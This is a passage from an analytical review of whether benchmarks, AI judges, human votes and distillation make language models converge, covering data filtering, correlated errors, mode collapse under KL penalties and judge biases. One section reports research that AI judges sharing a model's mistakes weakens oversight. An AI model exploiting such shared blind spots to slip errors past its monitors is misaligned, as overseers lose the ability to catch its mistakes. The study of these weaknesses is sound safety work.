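FineWeb-Edu, another well-known filter, keeps pages that are rated high in educational value by a classifier trained on a language model's ratings. It has become a common choice. For example, *Spokes* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing more varied text, compares its method against filtering by FineWeb-Edu scores, which it treats as the standard quality filter.

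*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* makes the indirect process explicit with a method called benchmark-targeted ranking. The researchers represented practice questions from a set of benchmarks and ten million web documents as embeddings. For each question, they ranked all the documents by similarity, then scored each document by its best rank for any question. They trained a classifier to predict these scores, applied it to the whole collection, and kept the top 10% of the text. They trained more than 500 models to compare this method with other filters. When they targeted ten standard benchmarks, a model needed roughly half as much computation as with DCLM, and about a fifth as much as with unfiltered text, to get the same results on those benchmarks.

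The gain had a price. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens of each kind of text, and tested them on the ten benchmarks and on 39 others:

| Text used for pretraining | Average on the ten standard benchmarks | Average on the 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Targeted at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |
| DCLM's filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

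Targeting a single benchmark had a much stronger effect, measured on models of the same size trained on a tenth as much text. A model trained on text chosen to resemble HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, scored 28.7% on the broad knowledge test MMLU, not far above guessing. The same kind of model scored 53.0% when its text was chosen to resemble MMLU. The benchmarks developers use can clearly influence what their models learn.

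Two other studies suggest that quality filters also narrow the text. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) finds that DCLM's filter probably keeps too much text that helps with reading comprehension and too little code. Adding code chosen for variety gave the best overall results. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) argues more generally that filtering by a single definition of quality reduces variety and leaves models with uneven abilities.

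Each model's training text can become narrower without becoming more like that of other models. If every developer uses DCLM's filter, their training text becomes more alike, but if each uses its own filter, every collection may shrink towards a different part of the web. The targeting study compared the documents chosen by its two versions and by DCLM's filter, and found that all three had 19% of their top documents in common. The researchers take this as a sign that there is no universal "high-quality" text on which filters converge. However, the overlap is far larger than chance, since three unrelated filters that each kept a tenth of the documents would have about 1% in common.

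Two developers could also reach similar benchmark scores after training on largely different text. DCLM's filter and the version aimed at the 39 benchmarks agreed on only 32% of documents, yet their models had nearly the same averages in both columns of the table. The two targeted versions agreed on more documents, 47%, but their models had different strengths.

The narrowing may also weaken as models grow. At small scale, keeping only the top 3% of the text gave the best results, but the researchers estimated that keeping the top 30% would be best with a thousand times the computation. Today's leading models use far more computation than that. The study did not examine how similar the models' answers were, or whether the differences lasted through post-training, so it is stronger evidence that benchmarks shape models than that they make models alike.

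### What a high score leaves open

Even if all developers use the same benchmark, it constrains only some of a model's behaviour. If two models each answer a fraction *a* of the questions correctly, they must agree on at least 2*a* − 1 of them. That is 60% of the questions if both models score 80%, and 98% if both score 99%. High scores therefore force agreement only on correct answers to the test's questions. Models that score well below 100% can still differ on many questions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* draws on research into "model multiplicity", the finding that many tasks allow equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions about the same person. For example, two lenders' models might be equally accurate but reject different applicants.

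*SLR-Eval* (2026) surveyed the public coding benchmarks that six large developers reported in 39 releases between October 2025 and October 2026. Of the 26 benchmarks, 24 specify in advance what the program must do and check whether it does so. None of them tests whether the required behaviour is a good idea. Selection on such tests favours models that reliably implement a specification, but two programs with very different structures can pass the same tests. If coding benchmarks alone drove homogenisation, we would expect different models' programs to become alike in what they do but to stay different in how they are written, unless some way of writing programs also made them pass more often.

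User interfaces offer a partial check on this, because they have definite requirements but can be designed in many ways. *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) gave fifteen models 160 briefs for screens such as a dashboard for a clinic's patient queue. Each brief listed content and functions that the page had to include but left its appearance and organisation open. The study scored each page on the share of requirements it met. It also scored how distinct two pages were, from 0 to 1, based mostly on the arrangement of their parts and partly on their colours. When people had labelled one pair of designs as distinct and another as not distinct, the measure gave the distinct pair the higher score about 85% of the time.

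Every model met more than 90% of the requirements. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, met 99.2%, and human designers met 98.0%. But for the same brief, pages by two companies' models were more alike than a model's page and a human's, with an average distinctiveness of 0.592 compared with 0.764. The models also changed little from one brief to another. The team wrote the briefs in pairs that had the same purpose but were for different kinds of product. A model's two pages for a pair had an average distinctiveness of 0.581, compared with 0.902 for the human pages.

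The comparison between companies is weaker than it looks. The 0.764 figure is the distance from humans to models, but the study did not collect several human designs for the same brief, so human designs might be far from the models' and still close to one another. The designers also worked from public galleries of existing designs, and the team works for Kombai, a company that makes AI tools for interface design. The comparison across paired briefs is sounder because it measures both sides in the same way, but it shows how much each model repeats itself, not how similar different companies' models are.

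Still, the results are evidence against one simple version of the selection argument, in which meeting the requirements forces pages to look alike. If it did, the models that met the most requirements should be the hardest to tell from the rest. But across the fifteen models, the reported scores for requirements and for distinctiveness from other companies' models have a rank correlation of about 0.19, which is slightly positive and, with so few models, indistinguishable from zero. GPT-6 Astra ranked second on the requirements and first in distinctiveness, while Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on the requirements and thirteenth in distinctiveness. Something other than pressure to satisfy the brief probably makes the pages similar. It could still be selection on a different score, such as people's votes for the page they like best.

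### Do better models make the same mistakes?

The strongest evidence that models with higher benchmark scores are more alike comes from the errors they make. Kim and colleagues used three datasets. The largest contains the answers of 349 open models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, collected by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The second, the source of the result for 71 models cited earlier, is Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 14,042 questions. For the third, the team had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared these ratings with those people had given to a subset of the pairs.

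On the Hugging Face questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong options would give 12.7%, because most of these questions have ten options. Every pair of models agreed more often than random guessing would produce, as did 97.5% of the pairs on HELM. The résumés have no single right answer, so the team measured how far each model's ratings departed from the human ratings and correlated these differences between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65.

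Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate which characteristics were associated with more agreement on errors. The table gives the estimated change in the agreement rate or, for the résumés, in the correlation. The last row is the sum of the study's separate terms for each model's accuracy and for the combination of the two.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pair from different companies | 0.398 | 0.602 | 0.653 |
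| Same company | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| Same base architecture | +0.076 | not available | not available |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +0.050 | +0.135 | +0.086 |

Models of similar size also agreed more. On HELM and the résumés, accuracy had a much larger effect than having the same developer. On Hugging Face, where every model's architecture is public, having the same architecture mattered more than a standard deviation of extra accuracy in both models. Together, the characteristics explained between 34% and 61% of the variation in agreement among pairs. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

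Some of the agreement may come from shared ancestry that companies have not disclosed. On HELM, a Google model and a model from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. No public statement connects the two models. Two companies selecting independently on the same scores would probably not produce agreement that close.

The errors have practical consequences. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if each employer had picked independently at random. Some of those applicants were surely a poor fit, so not all of the difference is harmful, but an applicant whom one model ranks too low has less chance of getting an interview through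 another.

In a second study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 settled questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 reported for human forecasters in earlier research, and concludes that the three models act almost like one.

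That comparison overstates the case, because every model's error includes the same outcome. Suppose that 40% of the events happen and that two forecasters choose their probabilities independently of the events and of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The variance is then 0.24 for the outcomes and 0.04 for the forecasts, so the correlation between the two forecasters' errors is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.04), or about 0.86, even though they share no bias. Forecasters who know something about the events would usually have a lower correlation, but models with largely independent judgement could still have one of 0.77. A fair test would compare the models with individual people on the same questions, using the same formula.

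All three models set the probability of "yes" too high on average, by between 0.07 and 0.14, which is better evidence of a common bias. Spiro also compared the models' average errors in five subject areas with those of Metaculus users before ChatGPT appeared, and found a correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the models learned the bias from human writing, but five subject areas are too few to establish it. Spiro lists common training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as possible causes, but doesn't try to separate them.

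### Why the link with accuracy does not show selection

Benchmark selection would produce the pattern that Kim and colleagues found, since the developers of the most accurate models presumably selected most heavily on benchmark scores, but the same pattern would also appear without any selection.

One reason is that accuracy comes largely from size and data. A larger model that trains on more of the public web learns more of what other large models learn, including common misconceptions. Suppose thousands of web pages repeat a false story about an inventor. A small model may not have learned the story and will guess, while two large models will both repeat it. Their errors match because they trained on the same text, whether or not their developers looked at a benchmark.

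Another explanation is that strong models miss mostly hard questions, while weak models miss many easy ones too. Hard questions often have one wrong option that is more tempting than the rest. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers the same and that more accurate models may tend to choose the wrong answers closest to the truth.

Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. Both leaderboards used questions based on MMLU, and Baack and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised it for containing many errors, including wrong answers marked as right. Suppose the key is wrong for 3 questions in 100. Two strong models that know the true answers will both give them, and so will appear to share three errors. If each strong model misses 10 questions according to the key, these three make up 30% of its apparent mistakes. For a weak model that misses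 40, they make up at most 7.5%. Accurate models would therefore seem to have more errors in common partly because they know more of the true answers.

Whether agreement is excessive also depends on how often independent models would agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can nearly disappear when an analyst chooses a different baseline for independence or a different population of models. For instance, if the baseline treats all questions as equally hard, an analyst will count agreement as monoculture even when it arises because some questions are hard for every model. The correlated errors are real and matter to anyone who combines several models, but we can't identify their cause from the correlation.

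### What a direct test would need

No known study varies the benchmarks that developers select on and then measures how alike the resulting models are across developers, but several come close. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) combines a mathematical model of companies competing on public evaluations with data from actual leaderboards. Companies converged in overall performance but kept different relative strengths, which the study attributes to differences in what each finds easy to improve. For example, a laboratory that is better at mathematics and one that is better at writing can compete for the same ranking and keep those strengths. The study states that its results do not establish that evaluation caused the convergence.

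Data-science contests match the four-step argument more closely, because all entrants see one public leaderboard and use it to choose their submissions. The contest site Kaggle bases its final ranking on separate, hidden test data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) compares the similarity of the programs submitted to each contest with the drop in their scores from the public leaderboard to the hidden data. Severe drops were about twice as common in the contests with the most similar programs, but a typical contest with similar programs did no worse than a typical one with varied programs. The result therefore links similarity to over-reliance on a shared score only where drops were severe, and the direction of causation is unclear. Entrants may converge because they all optimize for the leaderboard, or they may copy one another's programs and inherit the same weakness.

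The targeting study comes closest to an experiment because its researchers varied which benchmarks the training text targeted and held most other things constant. But they compared the models' scores, not the content or form of their answers. Someone with access to the models could test whether two trained on text for the same target answer open questions more similarly than two trained on text for different targets.

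A fuller test would start with several separate pools of candidate models, each with its own training text and methods, to represent different companies. The experimenter would pick one model from each pool by a common benchmark, then repeat the selection using a different benchmark for each pool, and again at random. If the models picked by the common benchmark resembled one another more than the random picks did, selection would be a cause of similarity. If the models picked by different benchmarks were just as similar as those picked by the common one, the choice of benchmark would matter less than the general ability that most benchmarks measure. Such an experiment looks feasible with small models, given that the targeting study trained more than 500. It should also test selection by scores from AI judges and human voters, because those scores reflect wording and layout, which an answer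 key doesn't cover.

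## Do AI judges and human votes reward one style?

Scoring against an answer key gives a correct answer the same mark regardless of the response's length, layout or tone. People and AI judges who compare two responses see these features too, so their preferences can influence a model's style directly.

An AI judge can supply the reward in reinforcement learning. It can also choose the better answer in each pair for preference optimisation, which saves the cost of human raters. Developers may then compare versions of a model on benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 questions) and Arena-Hard (500 difficult questions), which have no answer key and use an AI judge to compare two models' answers.

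### How training magnifies a small preference

A model that trains only for reward can drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the model moves away from the reference model, usually the version that training started from. For a single request, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer *y*, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability for it, and r(y) its reward. Training then looks for the probabilities that maximise

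Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard solution. The probabilities must add up to 1, which brings in a Lagrange multiplier, λ. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β (log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

so log π(y) equals log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials gives the optimum:

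π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The trained model starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. For two answers *a* and *b*, the constant cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

For example, the reference model might give two good answers 60% and 40% of the time. If the first answer's reward is 0.1 higher and β is 0.05, the ratio of their probabilities becomes 1.5 × e², or about 11, and the first answer's share rises to about 92%.

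A reward gap of 0.1 is small on the usual scale. Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers *a* to *b* is 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(a) − r(b)])). With a gap of 0.1, raters choose the higher-scoring answer 52.5% of the time. Training on the preferences of almost evenly split raters can therefore produce a model that gives one answer nearly every time.

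GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a loss of variety can be the correct result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. With a weak penalty, such as a β of 0.001, even small differences in reward leave effectively one answer. If two answers have equal rewards, as when a checker marks both correct, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β, so a good but rare answer stays rare relative to a common one.

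Researchers disagree about the penalty's role. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* blames it for giving too much weight to majority opinions, whereas *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that variety keeps falling without the penalty and that the penalty preserves some of it. An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) helps to reconcile them:

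−KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

The first term, the entropy, is larger when the model spreads its answers more evenly. The second is larger when the model gives answers that already have a high probability under the reference model. The penalty therefore encourages both variety and conventional answers. The same paper proves that the penalty prevents a complete collapse, because every answer that the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero, though that probability may be so small that users would almost never see the answer.

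The formula describes the target of training, but a real training run may miss it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that models often end up with a few answers even when other answers would earn the same reward, so training can narrow a model's range of answers more than the formula implies.

Preference training can make two models more or less alike, depending on whether their developers' judges and voters favour the same things. Suppose model A gives the two answers 60% and 40% of the time and model B gives them 40% and 60% of the time. They then give the same answer 48% of the time. If both train on a reward that favours the first answer by 0.1, with β again at 0.05, A gives the first answer 92% of the time and B 83%, and they match 78% of the time. If B's reward instead favours the second answer by the same amount, they match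 only 15% of the time.

### What AI judges favour

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) measured the biases of five AI judges using pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In some pairs the content was identical, but one answer used markdown (the simple code that produces headings, lists and bold text) and the other was plain prose. In others, one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other answer, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose the markdown or longer answer.

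| Judge | For markdown | For the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

All five judges favoured markdown, four of them strongly, although they come from four companies. They disagreed about length, but when Soumik cut off the end of one answer, every judge chose the longer, more complete one at least 88% of the time. Developers who use different judges from this list would therefore push their models towards similar layouts, but not necessarily similar lengths.

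Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs to check whether markdown simply made the answers easier to read. They preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the AI judges preferred it between 73% and 97% of the time, while GPT-4o, at 53%, was close to the human rate. The human figure is imprecise because it comes from only two people and 30 pairs, but the gap for the most biased judges is large. These judges are no longer the newest models, and biases can change between generations. All five judges showed almost no preference for whichever answer came first, a bias that earlier studies had found in AI judges.

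Developers can reduce some of these biases. AlpacaEval 2.0 corrects its scores for length. Soumik tried a procedure in which the judge scores each answer on several criteria, reasons step by step, and then repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. If the two verdicts differ, the result is a tie. On a set of comparisons with human votes, this procedure raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to distinguish from chance.

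Judges and raters may also favour familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and trace it to findings in psychology that people like text more when it is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + noise

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the extra credit for being typical, measured by how probable a base model finds the text. Putting this reward into the earlier optimum gives

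π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which exaggerates the reference model's existing leanings. When two answers are equally useful, the more typical one gains probability. If their probabilities start at 60% and 40%, a γ of 2 moves them to 69% and 31%, and a γ of 10 moves them to 98% and 2%.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. It uses 6,874 pairs in which both answers respond to the same request and have the same correctness rating. It estimates α at 0.57 using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model to measure typicality and at 0.65 using the GLM 4.5 base model, each with an error of 0.07. So people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. But equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clearer answer may be both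 more helpful and more probable. The estimates also can't be put directly into the formula to predict how much a real model's outputs would narrow, because they are based on the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

This bias could make models from different companies more alike even if the companies don't share a reward model. If their base models have learned from much the same text, each company's raters will favour answers that are typical of that text, and training will move all the models towards those answers.

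### Equally good answers with unequal scores

Requests with many good answers are a particular problem for reward models, which have to give every answer a number. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues tested how well such numbers match human opinion. For each of 50 open-ended requests, they collected ratings of 15 answers and comparisons of 10 pairs. Each item was judged by 25 people, giving 18,750 ratings and 12,500 comparisons. The team compared the average human verdicts with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The language models' scores were based on the probability each model assigned to the answer.

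All three kinds of score matched human ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality and when the raters disagreed with one another. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people consider equally good, and that training will then overvalue one of them.

Part of the drop is a statistical effect that would occur with any imperfect judge. A judge whose scores equal the true quality plus a constant amount of random error might have a correlation of 0.7 with quality. Among answers whose quality has only a quarter of the variance, the same judge's correlation would be about 0.44, because the error is larger relative to the differences in quality. The experiment therefore does not prove that judges become more error-prone when answers are close in quality. This is still a problem in practice, because reinforcement learning magnifies a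 0.1 gap in score between two equally good answers whether bias or random error caused it. For such errors to make different companies' models alike, however, the companies' judges must share them, and random errors would be shared only if the companies used the same reward model.

### Do models agree with one another more than with people?

Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared agreement among models with agreement among people on what matters in a text. Their human data were 2,523 readers' sets of highlights across 120 web documents, taken from a website where people highlight passages for their own use. They had eighteen models from eleven companies rank the sentences in each document by importance, and kept the top fifth.

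Everyone tends to highlight early sentences and sentences of certain lengths. The study therefore subtracted the overlap expected from position and length alone, then divided the rest by the number of sentences chosen. On this measure, the median pair of models had an excess agreement of 0.093, compared with 0.040 for two readers. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, it was 0.203. In a typical document, where each model or reader chose 14 of 70 sentences, those two models shared 8.7 and two readers shared 4.1. Ten pairs of older, simpler algorithms for picking sentences had a median excess agreement of almost exactly zero, so automatic selection alone does not explain the models' agreement.

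The size of the gap depends on the procedure. The study used each model's highest-ranked sentences, but when a reader had highlighted too many, it kept a random selection. When it also drew the models' sentences at random from a longer list, the gap between the leading pair and the readers halved to 0.082. The models also had the same instruction, whereas one reader may have been looking for a quotation and another for a statistic. Readers with a common task would probably agree more, though perhaps not as much as the models.

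Agreement between models rose from 0.056 for two models from 2024 to 0.178 for two from 2026. Their agreement with readers rose almost as fast but stopped at about the level of agreement among readers. Some limit is unavoidable because readers differ. Even someone who knew the crowd's favourite sentences would share only about 0.8 more sentences with a typical reader than position and length predict, and the best model already shared 0.7 more. The models have therefore learned most of what readers have in common, but they also agree on many choices that readers do not share.

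An AI judge that compares two summaries has to decide what they should include, although ranking sentences is a different task from judging answers. If AI judges agree with each other about what to include more than people do, replacing one company's judge with another's will change the verdicts less than replacing one human rater with another.

### Judges and models that make the same mistakes

A judge can also favour a model because the two share beliefs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similarly two models answer multiple-choice questions, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It begins with the observed agreement, c_obs. For each question, this is the chance that the two models choose the same option if each draws an answer from its own probabilities, and the measure averages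 it over all questions. The expected agreement, c_exp, is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × m

Here p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and *m* is the average of 1/(number of options − 1). The final score is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Two models that each give the correct option an average probability of 0.8 on ten-option questions have an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/9, or about 0.644. If they agree 75% of the time, κ is about 0.30. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as expected from their accuracy, and a negative κ means they agree less often. CAPA builds on an earlier measure called error consistency, which treats two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, but CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

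To find out whether judges favour similar models, the team used 8,707 difficult questions that could be asked with or without answer options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each of nine judges was to 39 other models. The judges then marked the same models' free-text answers as right or wrong, without seeing the correct solution. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version, Llama got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

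Better models resemble capable judges more, but they would also earn higher marks from a fair judge. When Goel and colleagues held accuracy constant, the correlation between similarity and marks fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine. The remaining correlation probably comes from shared mistakes and has little to do with style. If a judge has learned a false date for a battle, it will approve another model's answer that gives the same date and reject the right one. Companies that use such a judge to choose their models will tend to keep versions that share its mistakes. Giving the judge the correct solution should greatly reduce this effect.

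The team also compared 130 models on two large benchmarks. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to models from other developers in its group. More accurate models were more similar, as Kim and colleagues found with a different measure. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend. The trend was stronger in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that post-training has some influence. However, CAPA has the same weakness as Kim and colleagues' measure. It calculates expected agreement as if wrong answers were spread evenly across the options, although some are more tempting than others.

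These results matter for AI oversight, the use of models to evaluate other models or label their training data because people cannot check everything. If a model and its judge would each be wrong on 10% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 1% of questions, and on those the judge may miss the model's mistake. If the judge is instead wrong on half the questions the model misses, both are wrong on 5%. As models become more capable, people will find it harder to notice such mistakes and will rely more on AI judges, which is why Goel and colleagues consider the trend a safety risk.

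Models also tended to learn less from the labels of models similar to them. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned larger models on labels from smaller ones, in 12 pairings across 15 language tasks. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy on average and gained 7.4 points, more than the 4.1 points by which the smaller models had led them. The gain was larger when the two models were less alike at the start, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. This weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the initial difference in accuracy. All of these results are correlations on multiple-choice or similar tasks. Establishing cause would require making a model less similar without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem.

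A common response to judge bias is to use a mixed panel of judges. Soumik cites research in which varied panels gave more reliable verdicts, and other research in which more perspectives amplified some biases. A panel can cancel biases that point in different directions but not those that its members share. Averaged across Soumik's five judges, the preference for longer answers is 0.18, less than half that of the most length-biased judge, but the preference for markdown is still 0.53. A panel also can't correct factual mistakes that its members share, so if models' errors keep becoming more alike, a panel of the best models will improve less and less on a single judge.

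### When the judge also wrote the training text

Selection by AI judges and training on other models' outputs can reinforce each other when the same model judges and supplies the training text. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how judges score student models trained on the judges' own text. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 requests. The team fine-tuned copies of two base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the students against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

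Their score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher's judging exceeds the average of its win rates under the two judges. If a student wins 60% of comparisons according to its teacher and 40% according to the other judge, the average is 50%, and the teacher's figure is 20% above it. The score averages this excess over the two students in a pair. With Mistral students, it was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Results with Qwen students were similar.

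GPT-4o and Llama each rated models trained on the other's outputs about as highly as models trained on their own, so on these tests the two judges had much the same preferences, while Gemini's were different. Using all three as judges would not push models towards a single style. But Li and colleagues note that researchers often use the same top models, such as GPT-4, both to write training data and to evaluate the results. In that case, the winning models will tend to be those trained on the judge's outputs.

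The effect was smaller when the judge and teacher were less closely connected, but it did not always disappear. The results below are for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral student models.

| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training text | Score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Another model from the same series | 8.9% |
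| Another series from the same company | 2.8% |

The researchers also compared ways of learning from a model. The student scored 23.6% when it trained on the model's answers. It scored 5.2% when it first trained on human-written examples and the model then only chose the better of two answers written by others. This suggests that a model passes on more of what it favours by writing the answers than by choosing among them. However, the test covered one small student and a single round of training, and the effect of selection could grow over repeated rounds.

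Much of the bias came from the form of the students' answers. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style while keeping the content, the bias score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Neutralising the format instead reduced it to 9.8%, and changing the wording reduced it to 11.2%. The drops were smaller for Llama and Gemini. The judges could not recognise their own students' answers when asked, so a developer can't detect the bias by asking them.

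A judge may favour its own student because the student wrote the better answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) addresses this by comparing judges' scores with reliable independent judgements of quality. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* adds that search and question-answering systems built with an AI judge do produce results that people prefer. It warns instead of a feedback loop, in which a whole field builds systems with one judge and then measures its progress with the same judge. In a test on answers with human verdicts, Li and colleagues corrected GPT-4's scores against separate examples, which cut a measure of its bias towards its students from 17.8 to 7.3.

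### What human votes reward

Human voters also have preferences about style, though they avoid the biases specific to AI judges. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, where it ranked second. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed that the public release lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the site. The Arena's organisers published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder (2025), these showed that Meta's entry consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers. The organisers tightened their rules and said, in a statement quoted by Willison, that Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Neowin reported that the unmodified version later ranked below rivals that were months old.

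The case shows that a developer can score much higher on Arena by adapting a model to its voters, though Meta's two versions may have differed in more than style. It is weaker evidence that voting makes the models people use more alike, because Meta released a different version from the one that scored so well.

Singh and colleagues argue that a company which privately tests many variants and keeps the best score gains an advantage even if it has not improved its models. The best of 27 variants, the number they traced to Meta, would score about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten. Some of that lead would come from luck in the voting, which has no effect on style. The rest would come from traits voters like, which Willison suggests include bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. The organisers replied that they publish only the score of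 the model a company releases.

The Arena also gives developers material to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google had received 19.2% of its data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Companies that train on this data are therefore adapting their models to the same users. However, the experiment did not test whether models became more alike, and the model may have benefited from seeing the kinds of questions that Arena users ask. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

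The organisers' answer to stylistic advantages is style control. In its usual form, the formula that turns votes into ratings includes terms for differences in style, so that the log-odds of model A beating model B are

(θ_A − θ_B) + w · (x_A − x_B)

where θ is a model's rating, *x* describes features of its answer such as length and the number of headings and lists, and *w* is the estimated effect of those features on voters. If voters favour long answers, *w* absorbs the advantage and the rating no longer includes it. This gives a company less reason to choose a wordy version for the sake of its rank. But the correction only covers features that someone has thought to measure, so a flattering tone or an emoji could still help. It also applies to the ranking and leaves the votes themselves unchanged. A company that trains a reward model on the raw votes will still teach its model the voters'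 taste.

Even a mild human preference could lead a model to use one style almost all the time. If people truly preferred markdown 57% of the time, as in Soumik's small test, the reward gap would be 0.28. With β at 0.05, a model would go from using markdown in half its answers to using it in more than 99%. Replacing AI judges with people would therefore be more likely to change which style wins than to preserve a mix of styles.

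If preference scores are making models alike, the features those scores reward should converge first, and the evidence partly supports this. Qiu and colleagues found that open-weight models from different companies had become more alike in their use of lists and paragraphs, while their openings and closings had moved further apart. The optimum derived earlier allows for both, since a habit that earns no reward stays as common as it was in the reference model. Li and colleagues' students also kept recognisable styles, and a small classifier correctly identified which of the three teachers was behind an answer 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Headings do not fit this pattern. Most of Soumik's judges favoured markdown, which includes headings, yet models from different companies still differ widely in how much they use them, and two of the Allen Institute's models moved further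 apart in their use of headings during preference optimisation.

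## What does a model take over from another model's outputs?

Li and colleagues' student models kept recognisable marks of their teachers because of how they were trained. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text makes each token of the teacher's answers more probable, and it gives a token in a stock opening the same weight as a token in a proof step. The student therefore learns the teacher's writing style along with the content.

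### How training on text copies habits

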